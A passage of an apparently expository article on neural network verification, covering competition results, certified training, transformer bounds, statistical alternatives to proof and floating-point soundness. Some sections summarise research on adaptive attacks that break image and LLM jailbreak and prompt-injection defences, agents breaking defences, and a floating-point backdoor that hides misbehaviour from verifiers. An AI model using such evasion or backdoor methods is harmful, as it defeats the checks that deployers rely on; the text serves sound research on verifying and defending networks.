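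The largest network in the table has a perfect score, and transformers about 1,800 times smaller have the worst. These transformers have two or three layers and correctly classify only about 60% of ordinary test images, with ten classes to choose from. A change of 1/255 is the smallest brightness step a standard image file can record.

### Why the number of parameters misleads

The number of parameters mostly determines the memory and time needed to compute one set of bounds. How many sets a verifier needs depends on the number of undecided neurons, which depends on the input region as much as on the network.

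The first layer of VGG16 has about 3.2 million neurons, each of which takes input from a patch of three by three pixels. Changing a single pixel can affect at most 576 of those neurons, and the rest keep a fixed value. The affected area grows from layer to layer, but the changes may still be small enough to leave most neurons clearly active or clearly inactive. The 18 cases range from one altered pixel to all of them, and a proof for one altered pixel covers very few of the possible changes to an image, even in a network with 138 million weights.

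A small number of inputs also limits the number of cases. Each neuron in the first layer cuts the input space in two along a flat boundary, and n such cuts in a space with d dimensions produce at most

C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d)

pieces, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For the first layer of an aircraft network, with 50 neurons and five inputs, this is about 2.4 million. Without the limit on inputs, 50 neurons would have 2^50 combinations of states, about a quadrillion. Later layers cut the pieces further, but a verifier for five inputs starts with an enormous advantage over one for 3,072. The image generators in the table benefit in the same way, and each case allows only a small range for each of their five inputs.

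Zero weights can also inflate parameter counts. One benchmark has networks with up to 67 million parameters and two inputs, and α,β-CROWN settled all 32 cases. Most of the weights are zero because the designers had to combine separate calculations into one large network so that ordinary tools could read it.

The quadrotor controller, with 275 parameters, is by far the smallest network in the table, yet only α,β-CROWN and vibecheck could prove anything about it. NNV found nine counterexamples and PyRAT found eight, but neither produced a proof. The controller's property has to hold across a wide region of flight states, whereas a robustness property for a photograph covers only tiny changes to that one image.

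A benchmark for indoor robots, in which the camera itself moves, shows most clearly how small such a neighbourhood can be. The tools did very well, and α,β-CROWN settled 99 of 100 cases for networks with up to 7.4 million parameters. But the camera movements were of the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or a four-thousandth of a degree, much smaller than those caused by a robot rolling over a cable.

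### How the choice of cases changes the score

Some people who propose benchmarks remove the easy cases so that the results better separate good tools from bad ones. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the vision transformer benchmark, removed every image for which a standard attack found a counterexample and every image that a simple CROWN-like method could verify quickly. The 61.5% is therefore the share settled among the harder images that remained, and the share for all images would be higher.

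The results of SuperSimple, the basic tool that computes bounds without splitting, show the effect of this filter. On the classifiers with 100 and 200 classes, from which the α,β-CROWN team had also removed the easy proofs, SuperSimple proved nothing. It found 33 and 35 counterexamples respectively, almost as many as the winner.

Another benchmark allows a direct comparison, because α,β-CROWN was run twice on the same six image classifiers. The benchmark's proposer, Konstantin Kaulen, first gave the tool up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 robustness questions, and it settled 95% of them. Kaulen then picked 60 questions for the competition, including 18 that had timed out in the first run, so that difficult ones were well represented. With less time per question, α,β-CROWN settled 63% of the 60.

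A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases, while the next best tool reported 123. Ladner and colleagues warn that this benchmark may not expose a tool that wrongly declares properties proved, because filtering removed nearly all the cases with a known counterexample. ACT gave wrong answers on other benchmarks, so its 200 proofs are weak evidence that transformers have become easy to verify.

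Developers also tune their tools to the competition. In *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, König (2025) ran eight verifiers with their default settings, as an ordinary user would, on 79 image classifiers from earlier research. Each colour value could change by up to 0.012, or about three steps of brightness. The experiments took about one year of GPU time and 16 years of CPU time.

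For ReLU networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the three tools that use graphics processors settled 2,364 of 2,500 cases (95%) between them. They found 2,262 of these not robust and proved 102 robust. For networks trained on handwritten digits, the same tools settled 2,308 of 2,500 cases and proved 2,180 of them robust. A high share of settled cases can thus come from robust or non-robust networks, so a safety engineer also needs to know how many cases were proved robust.

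König also found that the three tools complement each other. Only 948 digit cases were settled by all three, well under half of those settled by at least one. When one verifier returns "unknown", another may still settle the case.

### What has moved the limit

Much of the progress since Reluplex has come from hardware and methods that suit it. A graphics processor can compute bounds for many thousands of cases at once, because every case requires the same multiplications with slightly different numbers. In König's study, the tools that use graphics processors settled more than twice as many CIFAR-10 cases as the five that don't, although the tools also differed in their algorithms.

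Faster machines do not stop the work from growing exponentially. If every undecided neuron doubles the work, a machine a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more undecided neurons in the same time, since 2^10 is 1,024. Methods that prevent cases from arising help more.

Cutting planes are one such method. Suppose the verifier finds that neurons 1, 2 and 3 can never be active together. With the switches δ from the mixed-integer encoding, it can record this as

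δ1 + δ2 + δ3 ≤ 2.

The relaxed problem allows fractional switch values, so without this constraint all three could equal 0.9, giving a bound that no real input attains. The constraint rules this out because the sum would be 2.7. It applies to every remaining case, and α,β-CROWN derives many such constraints from the cases it has already closed.

### Training networks to be provable

Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify. Certified training surrounds each training image with a small box of similar images, computes bounds on the network's outputs over the whole box, and penalises the network if those bounds allow a wrong answer. This produces weights for which simple bounds are tight. Interval bounds are too loose to train on alone, so a common method combines this penalty with the ordinary loss on the worst image that an attack can find in the box.

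The resulting networks are less accurate. Ladner and colleagues give figures for Kaulen's six classifiers, and three of the six are shown here. "Proved" is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and on which α,β-CROWN proved it robust.

| Images and permitted change | Accuracy | Proved | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
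| TinyImageNet (200 classes), 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Ordinary networks classify more than 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. A developer who wants proofs for changes of eight brightness steps has to accept errors on about four in ten ordinary images, and gets a proof for only about one image in three. Few people would put such a network in a car, where errors on unaltered images are much more common than attacks with computed noise. The tradeoff might make more sense for a security camera that somebody has a motive to fool, but probably not at these accuracies.

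Verification time can distort the choice between two networks, as Kaulen's wider version of the first network shows. The wider network is more accurate (85.4%), but the verifier proved fewer of its cases robust (60.3%) and timed out on 14.3%. If every timed-out case were robust, the wider network would reach 74.6% and the narrower one 72.6%. The wider network may therefore be more robust despite having fewer proofs, but this won't be known until a verifier resolves the remaining cases.

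### Splitting one verification over several processors

Large language models run on many processors because no single one can hold their weights. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) applies two techniques for training such models to the library behind α,β-CROWN, using two graphics processors throughout.

Tensor parallelism splits the calculation in each layer between two processors. For a very wide network, this cut the peak memory on each processor from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. In deeper networks, the processors would have to exchange data constantly to compute good bounds, so the program uses interval bounds for some layers instead. In a six-layer digit classifier, this loosened the final bounds by as much as 792, leaving them correct but too loose to be useful for a proof.

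Fully sharded data parallelism splits only the storage of the weights. Each of two processors holds half of them and reassembles each layer just before using it. The bounds are therefore identical to those from a single processor, and peak memory fell by 34–39% on wide networks. The saving disappears once the verifier starts splitting into cases, because it keeps the adjustable slopes of the relaxation for every neuron in every open case. For one small network, these slopes took up about 1.5 gigabytes and the weights only 1.5 megabytes, so dividing the weights between two processors saved no memory.

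This result is mainly useful for locating the bottleneck. Adding processors to hold a larger network, as language-model developers do, will not alone make complete verification of it possible. As a next step, Vorobyov and Ilyushin propose dividing up the slopes or giving each processor its own share of the cases.

### Transformers

Attention, the operation that distinguishes transformers from older networks, is hard to bound for two reasons. First, it scores each token against every other token by multiplying pairs of numbers and adding the products, and both numbers in each pair depend on the input, whereas an ordinary layer multiplies by fixed weights. Second, a function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, so each weight depends on all the scores. Attention then uses these weights to form a weighted average.

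Suppose two numbers q and k each lie between −1 and 1. Two flat upper bounds for their product are

q·k ≤ q − k + 1 and q·k ≤ k − q + 1.

At q = 1 and k = −1 the product is −1, and the first bound gives 3 while the second gives −1. At q = −1 and k = 1 these values are swapped. An established method always used the first kind of bound. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) lets the verifier choose a mixture of the two for every product and adjust the mixtures by gradient steps, as α-CROWN does with its slopes. For models with six layers, the largest change the verifier could prove harmless grew by a factor of up to 3.6. With one layer there was little or no gain, because the error from loose bounds becomes large mainly when it passes through many layers.

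Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, improved the other step. Suppose attention averages the values 0, 1 and 2, and each gets a raw weight between 1 and 3 before the weights are scaled to add up to 1. To find the lowest possible average, a verifier could try all eight combinations of extreme weights. They proved that it only has to sort the values and give the maximum weight to the smallest few, which leaves four candidates:

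- no value gets weight 3: (0 + 1 + 2)/3 = 1
- only the smallest does: (0 + 1 + 2)/5 = 0.6
- the two smallest do: (0 + 3 + 2)/7 = 0.71
- all three do: (0 + 3 + 6)/9 = 1

The minimum is 0.6. Bounding each scaled weight separately would give only 0.43. For 128 tokens the method needs 129 candidates instead of 2^128.

For small networks that tell a handwritten 0 from a 1, this raised the share of correctly classified images with a robustness proof from 20.3% to 77.8%, allowing changes of up to 0.03 in each brightness value. With all ten digits, the share rose from 0.1% to 1.2%. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also proved that no method can do better using only a separate range for each score. Further gains require tracking how the scores depend on each other, which takes more memory and time.

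The shape of the input region matters for transformers too. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tries to prove statements about single attention heads, the parts of a layer that each compute their own set of weights, in BERT-tiny, a very small language model. For example, one statement is that a head gives its greatest weight to the same token for every input in a region. Proving this doesn't require analyzing the softmax step, because the token with the highest score always gets the greatest weight. Two heads looked the same on every measure when the region was a small ball around one input sentence, but a region built from paraphrases of that sentence revealed a difference between them.

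Liu and colleagues' models are among the larger text transformers with published robustness proofs. Their six-layer classifiers, which decide whether a review is positive or negative, have roughly nine million weights, excluding the table that turns words into numbers. They also verified TinyBERT, a compact four-layer model that people use in practice. Each proof covers slight changes to the numbers representing one word in one sentence. *ZonoGPT*, a September 2026 paper from the NeuralSAT team that Ladner and colleagues cite, works towards a method for verifying larger, GPT-style models.

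Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, an open-weight language model from 2025, has 61 layers and about a trillion parameters, some 100,000 times as many as the six-layer classifiers. The properties people want to prove differ even more. A review classifier runs once and gives one of two answers, whereas a chatbot runs once for each token, so a proof about a 200-token answer must cover 200 linked runs, each with thousands of possible tokens. Users can also type anything, and a proof for a small region around one sentence leaves out nearly all of those inputs.

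### Whether AI-written proofs change this

The AI systems that now write computer-checked mathematics have already changed how people build verifiers. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak used the coding agent Claude Code to build vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, in two months. It gave no wrong answers and settled only 56 fewer cases than α,β-CROWN, the product of years of work at several universities. Bak's group also entered nnenum, which it has developed since 2020, but that verifier came eleventh. Most of vibecheck's techniques were already known, although its developers think its method of splitting cases on a graphics processor may be new.

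This saves a good deal of labour, because a company with an unusual network no longer needs a research group to adapt a verifier to it. But the verifier already worked through the cases automatically, and the difficulty was how many there were.

An AI prover could reduce that number if it found structure that a standard verifier misses. In the earlier example of 150 independent copies of a tiny network, proving the copies one at a time takes 450 cases instead of about 4 × 10^71. An AI system could well notice that the copies are independent, write the general argument and have a proof checker confirm it. We don't yet know whether trained networks contain much structure of this kind. The network that had learned to add did, but that may not carry over to tasks like recognising pedestrians, which may lack the short description that addition has.

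Proof length probably limits any prover, however good it is at finding proofs. A counterexample is always short because it is a single input. If every true property of a ReLU network also had a short proof that a computer could check quickly, the complexity classes NP and coNP would be equal, and most experts believe they are not. If they differ, some true properties have only extremely long proofs in any proof language. Like NP-completeness, this limit concerns the worst networks and does not rule out short proofs for useful ones.

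None of this supplies a specification. An AI system can draft one, and probably many, but somebody still has to judge whether "every pedestrian" in the formula covers every pedestrian on the road. Verification is most promising for tasks where the requirement is already precise and the network is small. One example is the docking spacecraft that closed-loop tools could not verify in 2026, since its speed limit can be written in one line and its controller is tiny by current standards. A Lyapunov function might prove that the spacecraft stays within the limit, and AI systems can propose candidates until one passes the check.

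## Whether sampling and search can replace proof

When a verifier runs out of time, an engineer can still draw inputs at random or search for a counterexample, and both work on networks of any size. People often report the results in the language of proof, but there are three different claims they might be making:

1. Nobody has found a counterexample.
2. Counterexamples are rare. For example, with 95% confidence they make up less than 0.1% of the inputs from a stated distribution.
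3. No counterexample exists.

Suppose a component adds up thirty inputs, each between 0 and 1, and the property is that the sum never exceeds 28. The property is false, because the sum is 30 when every input is 1. A search that raises every input to its limit finds this counterexample on the first attempt. But if a tester draws the inputs uniformly at random, the chance of exceeding 28 is about 2^30/30!, or 4 × 10^-24, per draw. After a billion draws, the tester will almost certainly have found no counterexample, and can correctly claim that violations are very rare.

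### What a search can settle

Finding a counterexample is as conclusive as a proof. One benchmark in the 2026 verification competition tested whether the aircraft networks are monotonic, and four tools found violations in all 50 cases.

Simple searches find most of the violations that sophisticated tools find. Ladner and colleagues report that SuperSimple, the basic gradient-based tool, found 1,007 in the main part of that competition. The winner, α,β-CROWN, found 1,182. But SuperSimple found none in SoundnessBench, a benchmark designed to hide counterexamples from standard attacks. A failed search supports only the first claim, and how strongly it does so depends on how good the search was.

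### SobolBox

SobolBox, a tool by Sarthak Das of the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, goes further and reports that a property holds when the range of outputs it finds contains no violation. To find that range, it runs the network on a Sobol sequence, a list of points that covers the input region more evenly than random draws, then adjusts the most extreme points to push the outputs lower or higher. Das describes these "holds" verdicts as high-confidence but unsound.

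A range built from the outputs a search has found is unsound because it may be narrower than the true range, whereas interval bounds always contain the true range.

The 2025 competition tested these verdicts against tools that search differently. The organisers check a claimed counterexample by running the network on it again, but rounding differs between machines, so a tiny violation on one can disappear on another. Kaulen and colleagues therefore scored the competition twice, once with strict replay and once with a tolerance of one millionth.

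| SobolBox in 2025 | Strict replay | With tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| "Holds" verdicts credited | 1,122 | 740 |
| Of these, on the sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 795 | 413 |
| Results judged incorrect or lacking a counterexample | 55 | 437 |

Applying the tolerance overturned 382 verdicts, all on safeNLP. For those cases, other tools had submitted counterexamples that failed the strict replay but passed with the tolerance.

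The strict figures can't be right. SobolBox got credit for 795 "holds" verdicts on safeNLP and α,β-CROWN for 647 violations, but the benchmark has only 1,080 cases. In at least 362 of them, the tools must have received credit for opposite answers. With the tolerance, the two totals add up to no more than 1,080. α,β-CROWN also proved that the property holds in the other 433 cases, so nearly half of SobolBox's 795 verdicts were probably wrong.

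A tolerance can create errors too. In the two-neuron network used to explain verification, y never exceeds 2 while x1 is at most 1. If the checker accepts x1 = 1.000001, y is 2.000002 and a true property appears false. Ladner and colleagues changed the rules for 2026 to prevent this. The input must now lie exactly within the stated region. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found the input still gets its points, but the organisers no longer use the result to mark another tool's "holds" verdict as wrong. Three tools still found 662 violations in safeNLP under these rules, so the tolerance probably did not cause the 2025 violations.

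SobolBox was much more conservative in 2026. It got credit for 204 "holds" verdicts and had two incorrect results, both on image generators. On safeNLP it gave no "holds" verdicts and found 203 of the 662 violations, while SuperSimple's gradient search found all 662.

All but one of the 204 verdicts concerned networks with at most five varying inputs. Sampling should work on these, because a few thousand points can densely cover a region with so few dimensions. Complete verifiers settled every case in the benchmarks that account for 195 of the verdicts, and we know those 195 are correct only from the verifiers' results.

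Samples can form part of a proof if the analyst knows how fast the output can change. In the two-neuron network, y changes by at most 2 per unit of x1 and 1 per unit of x2. Suppose the network is run on a 7 by 7 grid of points spaced a third apart. Every input is within a sixth of some grid point in each direction, so its output differs from the output at that point by at most 2/6 + 1/6 = 0.5. No grid point gives more than 2, so y never exceeds 2.5. This takes 49 runs, but a grid with the same spacing for thirty inputs would take 7^30, or about 2 × 10^25.

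Matching the search to the problem helps more than adding samples. In the benchmark built from logic puzzles, a violation requires every input to be exactly 0 or 1, and evenly spread samples almost never meet that condition. In 2025, SobolBox found 10 of the 50 violations and had 33 incorrect results. In 2026, it rounded its samples to 0 or 1 and found 49. It also stopped reporting "holds" in this mode, because a random search can always miss a violation.

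### Defences that passed their authors' tests

The history of adversarial attacks shows that a failed search can be badly misleading. After researchers found in 2013 that tiny changes to an image can make a classifier mislabel it, many groups published defences. They typically attacked their own network, failed to fool it and reported that it was robust.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine such defences from a single conference. Seven of them worked largely by making the gradient useless to an attacker. For example, a defence might round each brightness value to one of a few levels before the network reads it. A slight change to a pixel then usually has no effect on what the network reads, so the gradient is zero and gives an attack no direction to follow, even though the counterexamples still exist. Athalye and colleagues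 kept the rounding when running the network but ignored it when computing the gradient, which gave a good enough direction. Where a defence added randomness, they averaged the gradient over many runs. They broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially.

Later authors knew about these attacks and designed tests for their own defences. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still got around all thirteen of the newer defences they examined, most of which had passed such tailored tests.

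One older method that has held up is adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images. It still gave 47% accuracy on small colour photographs under the attacks of Athalye and colleagues, and stronger attacks have since lowered that figure only slightly. By 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues had reached 73.7% accuracy on the same kind of photographs, under a standard set of attacks that could change each colour value by up to 8/255. Among networks trained to be provable, the highest share of images proved robust to changes of that size was 35.5%. These are different networks, so the gap may exist because the provable networks are less robust, because attacks miss counterexamples in the others, or both.

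The same pattern appeared with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and against malicious instructions hidden in documents. Most of the papers proposing these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

AI systems can now carry out some of these attacks. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini and colleagues reported that a language-model agent broke 75% of the defences written as student exercises but only 13% of those from research papers. These results are from early 2025 and are probably out of date.

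Search quality still varied widely between tools in 2026. One competition benchmark uses traffic-sign networks whose neurons output only −1 or +1, so their slopes are zero almost everywhere, as with the rounding defence. On 45 cases, α,β-CROWN found 36 violations and vibecheck found 22. PyRAT found only one, so an engineer who had no other tool might have thought these networks fairly robust.

### Randomized smoothing

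Randomized smoothing avoids the search for counterexamples by changing the classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) gave the now standard version in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Their method makes many copies of the image and adds different random noise to each, drawn for every colour value from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The network classifies all the copies, and the most common class is the answer.

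If the winning class gets a share p of the votes, with p above one half, the answer stays the same for every change to the image of length less than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and R is 0.64.

The formula is based on the worst case, in which a change to the image loses votes as fast as possible. Changing the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. Votes are lost fastest when the network gives the winning class to everything on one side of a flat boundary and the change moves the cloud straight towards that boundary. If 90% of the cloud starts on the winning side, its centre is 1.28 standard deviations (1.28σ) from the boundary, and a shift of that distance ties the vote. Cohen and colleagues proved that no other network with the same starting share could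 lose its majority after a smaller shift.

Nobody can compute p exactly, so the program estimates a lower limit from a sample. With 100,000 copies and 99,000 votes for the winner, p is at least 0.989 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 1.14 for σ = 0.5. Even a unanimous vote gives a radius of only 1.91, because p could still be slightly below 1. The certificates are therefore statistical, and an average of up to one in 1,000 photographs may receive a false one.

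Smoothing works with networks of any size or design, since the program only counts votes. This made it the first method to give useful certificates on ImageNet, a set of ordinary photographs in 1,000 classes. The table shows the share of test images that the classifier gets right and certifies at each radius. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) raised these shares by passing each noisy copy through an image-generating model that removes the noise.

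| Radius | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Carlini and colleagues, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 71% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 54% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 30% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 13% |

DensePure, a 2023 method, removes the noise from each copy several times and takes another vote. It reached about 78% at a radius of 0.5 but needed much more computation.

These radii are smaller than they look. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each colour value, where values run from 0 to 1. Changing all 150,528 values by one brightness step (1/255) gives a change of length 1.52. A radius of 0.5 therefore covers a change of almost half the full range to one value, but not the smallest possible change to every value at once. Several groups showed in 2020 that other kinds of noise do little better against changes spread over a whole image.

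The certificate also covers only the voting classifier, so an operator who installs the original network has no guarantee. Running the voting classifier takes far more computing. With 1,000 copies per frame, a car camera recording 30 frames per second needs 30,000 network runs per second. Noise also lowers ordinary accuracy. With σ = 1, the classifier of Cohen and colleagues got only 44% of unaltered photographs right, compared with about 76% for a standard network of the same design.

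### Conformal reachability

Smoothing can't help an engineer who has to keep the network as it is. The verifier NNV includes a method for this situation, which Hashemi and colleagues developed for networks that label every pixel of an image. The method uses conformal prediction, which turns a sample into a range that will contain most future values.

In its simplest form, the program draws some inputs from the region and records the average and typical spread of every output. It then draws a second sample of m inputs and scores each one by the largest deviation of any output from its average, divided by that output's spread. The largest score, multiplied by each output's spread, gives the distance a box extends on either side of that output's average. If the whole box satisfies the property, the program reports success.

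By the 3/n rule, 3,000 scores give 95% confidence that at least 99.9% of inputs drawn in the same way produce outputs inside the box. The program can also discard the largest score as an outlier and use the second-largest to set the box, which with 8,000 inputs still covers at least 99.9% of inputs, with 99.7% confidence. As in other sampling tests, the number of runs doesn't depend on the size of the network, so the method works where exact bounds take too long.

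For the thirty-input sum, a conformal box would stay well below 28, and the program would report success. The statement about 99.9% of inputs would be true even though the property is false.

The competition uses one label for both kinds of success. On a 2025 benchmark of image classifiers with 100 classes, NNV reported that the property held in 190 of 200 cases, while α,β-CROWN proved 100 and found counterexamples for 29. NNV came first on this benchmark under strict replay, but with the tolerance, 19 of its verdicts were wrong and its score fell to zero. Kaulen and colleagues don't say whether the conformal method produced those 19, but one would expect it to make errors of this kind. In 2026 NNV reported 93 "holds" verdicts on the same benchmark and had no incorrect results on any benchmark. A competition should still list the two kinds of verdict separately to compare tools fairly.

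### Rare answers from one prompt

Language models are too large for exact bounds on their behaviour, so statistical claims are attractive. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) study how likely a model is to give a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. The only randomness comes from token sampling. A separate checker classifies answers as harmful or not, and once an answer becomes harmful, it counts as harmful whatever follows.

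Ordinary sampling gives an upper bound on this probability. Nazeri and colleagues prove a lower bound, which needs no confidence level, by treating all possible answers as a tree in which every branch is a token with a known probability. Suppose the model starts with "Sure" with probability 0.001, and after that produces a harmful phrase with probability 0.2. The total probability of harm is then at least 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.0002. Adding further harmful branches can only raise the bound.

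The tree is too large to search completely, so the program needs a heuristic for choosing which branches to explore. Nazeri and colleagues average the model's internal activations over 64 harmful answers and over 64 harmless ones, and call the difference between the two averages a "harmful direction". The search prioritizes likely branches whose activations point in that direction. Choosing branches poorly makes the bound smaller, but the bound is still valid.

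The table gives results for Microsoft's Phi-4 and Meta's Llama 3.2 3B at the same setting, in which each method could generate about 1,000 tokens.

| Request | Model | Proved lower bound | Upper bound, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingredients of an explosive, for peaceful use | Phi-4 | 3 × 10^-14 | 28% |
| Ingredients of an explosive, for a bomb | Llama | 4 × 10^-7 | 5% |
| Software for breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi | Llama | 4 × 10^-8 | 9% |
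| Ways to rob a bank | Llama | 2 × 10^-8 | 12% |

The true probability may lie anywhere between the two bounds, which differ by a factor of about nine trillion in the first row and more than 100,000 in the second. The upper bounds are loose because 1,000 tokens make few answers. The 28% bound, for example, is based on only eleven clean answers. A million clean answers would lower it to about four in a million, and many developers could afford to sample that many for an important prompt.

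A safety case needs an upper bound, because a lower bound can only show that a model is unsafe. The upper bound still comes from sampling. In principle, the tree could also give a proved upper bound, by adding up the probabilities of harmless answers and subtracting the total from 1. But if each of 128 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about one in 700,000, so the search would have to visit an enormous number of answers to cover most of the probability.

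The method is more useful as a search. In one experiment, it found that the model gave a harmful answer after starting with the unlikely token "IAA". A developer can use such examples in further training.

The checker determines which answers count as harmful, and in three of the four experiments it was a list of three words or names. In the Wi-Fi experiment, one flagged answer contains a warning that hacking is illegal, followed by a mention of Scapy, a common networking library. Many people wouldn't call that answer harmful, but it counts towards the bound.

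### Rare outputs over many inputs

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2025), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center studied the opposite case, in which the model always chooses the most likely next token and the randomness is in the input. They defined eight input distributions, such as one resembling computer code, in which each token is drawn independently. They asked how often a model would output a given rare token next. The models were small transformers with one, two or four layers.

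To measure the true probabilities, the researchers ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs and kept tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs, too few for most of these tokens to appear even once.

One group of methods uses importance sampling, which draws inputs from an altered distribution and corrects for the change. Suppose an output occurs only if the first two tokens are "A" and "B", each with probability 0.001. The true probability is one in a million. If the tester draws each of them with probability 0.5 instead, the output appears in a quarter of the samples. Each appearance is weighted by (0.001/0.5)², or four millionths, so the estimate is a quarter of that, which is one in a million. It is hard to know which tokens to favour, and Wu and Hilton used the network's gradients to find them. If the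 search misses another combination that triggers the output, the estimate is too low.

The other group of methods works even if the output never appears in the samples. These methods record how far the rare token's score falls short of the winning score and extrapolate. If the shortfall averages 20 with a standard deviation of 4, the token wins only when the shortfall drops five standard deviations below its average, which happens about three times in ten million under a normal distribution. Real scores may not follow a normal distribution that far from the average, and a slightly different distribution changes the estimate by orders of magnitude.

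Importance sampling was the more accurate of the two methods, and both did better than plain sampling. But the results are estimates with no bound on their error. Wu and Hilton also corrected each method's results using other tokens whose true probabilities they knew, and nobody would know those probabilities for a large model.

### When somebody chooses the input

| Result | What has to be random | How an attacker gets around it |
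|---|---|---|
| Conformal box | The input, drawn from a chosen distribution over the region | Picks an input from the uncovered 0.1% |
| Randomized smoothing | Only the noise that the operator adds | Makes a longer change, or rotates the image |
| Bounds for one prompt | The model's choice of tokens at fixed settings | Rewrites the prompt or asks many times |
| Wu and Hilton's estimates | The input tokens, drawn independently | Writes a text that the distribution almost never produces |

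Three of the four results in this table assume that nobody is choosing inputs to cause a failure. Smoothing is the exception. The operator controls the noise, so the certificate holds against an attacker who knows the network and chooses the worst change within the radius.

The failure rate can be higher in use than in the test if the inputs follow a different distribution. If no input is more than k times as likely in use as in the test, the failure rate is at most k times as high. With k = 10, a bound of 0.1% becomes 1%, which may still be acceptable. But an attacker who has found a single counterexample can send it every time, so no useful k exists and the failure rate can be 100%.

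The bounds for a fixed prompt give less assurance the more often the prompt is repeated. If each answer has a four in ten million chance of being harmful, a million attempts have about a 33% chance of producing at least one harmful answer.

A statistical bound is reasonable evidence about how a network handles sensor noise, weather or ordinary customers, provided the tester sampled from a similar distribution. If someone has a motive to fool the network, they may look for a failing input that the sampling missed. Only a proof or a smoothing certificate rules out such an input, and only within the region it covers.

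## Whether a result holds for the software that is deployed

A proof covers every input in a specified region, but usually for an idealised network. Most verifiers assume exact arithmetic on real numbers. The deployed software rounds after almost every operation, runs on a particular chip and often uses compressed weights. The proof applies to that software only if these differences are too small to change the result.

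### Rounding and the order of addition

Suppose a calculator keeps three significant digits and adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right. The first step gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and the second step gives 100 again. If the calculator adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101.

Computers round in the same way, but in binary. A 32-bit floating-point number, the usual format for neural networks, keeps 24 binary digits. It can store 16,777,216 (2^24) but not 16,777,217. The sum 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 is therefore 0 when computed from left to right, and 1 if the program subtracts before adding the 1. With 64-bit numbers, the result is 1 in both orders.

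A neuron with 50 inputs adds up 50 products, and the ONNX file that describes the network doesn't specify the order of addition. Graphics processors split long sums into parts and may combine the parts in a different order on each run, so even the same machine can give slightly different outputs for the same input.

Rounding can also make a property proved for real numbers false for the deployed code. The function x/(1 + |x|), which some networks use instead of a ReLU, never falls as x rises. But *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that it can fall in 32-bit arithmetic, where it gives 0.9375 for x = 15 and 0.93749994 for x = 15.00000286.

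### Counterexamples in networks proved robust

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) looked for inputs that violate a property that a verifier had reported as proved. They used MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming, and image classifiers trained to resist attacks.

Researchers produced a counterexample inside a region where MIPVerify had ruled one out. They started with an image around which MIPVerify had declared the network robust, and darkened it until the verdict was about to change. They then used the verifier to find, within the permitted region, the image on which the correct class had the smallest lead. Finally, they made random changes of up to two ten-millionths to that image until rounding errors put another class ahead.

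They did this for five ways the PyTorch framework can compute the same layer. Each rounds differently, so they had to search for counterexamples separately for each. Ordinary photographs are rarely so close to the boundary between two classes that rounding changes the network's answer, but an attacker who controls the input can search for one that is.

In 2021, Zombori and colleagues fooled a complete verifier in a different way, by exploiting rounding errors in its mixed-integer solver. Verifiers that compute bounds and round them outwards don't have this weakness.

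### Sound in theory but not in deployment

A verifier that rounds outwards rounds each lower bound down and each upper bound up, so its range always contains the exact result. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, prove that the range may still exclude the result the deployed software computes. If the verifier computes 16,777,216 − 16,777,216 + 1, its range contains only the number 1. Deployed software that adds the 1 first gets 0. More precise arithmetic in the verifier would not help, because 1 is already the exact answer.

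An attacker who supplies the network can turn this into a backdoor. Let s be the sum above. A neuron that computes ReLU(1 − s) returns 0 in exact arithmetic, so it has no effect on the network the verifier analyses. If the deployed software computes s as 0, the neuron returns 1, and a large weight on that output can raise the score of the wrong class. Szász and colleagues built networks that respond in this way to the order or precision of the arithmetic, and every verifier they tested failed to bound the deployed network's output correctly. The attacker must know about the machine the network will run on, so the attack mainly concerns buyers who accept networks from suppliers they don't trust.

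Standard error analysis offers a remedy in principle. For n numbers added in any order, the rounding error in 32-bit arithmetic is at most about

(n − 1) × 2^-24 × (the sum of their sizes).

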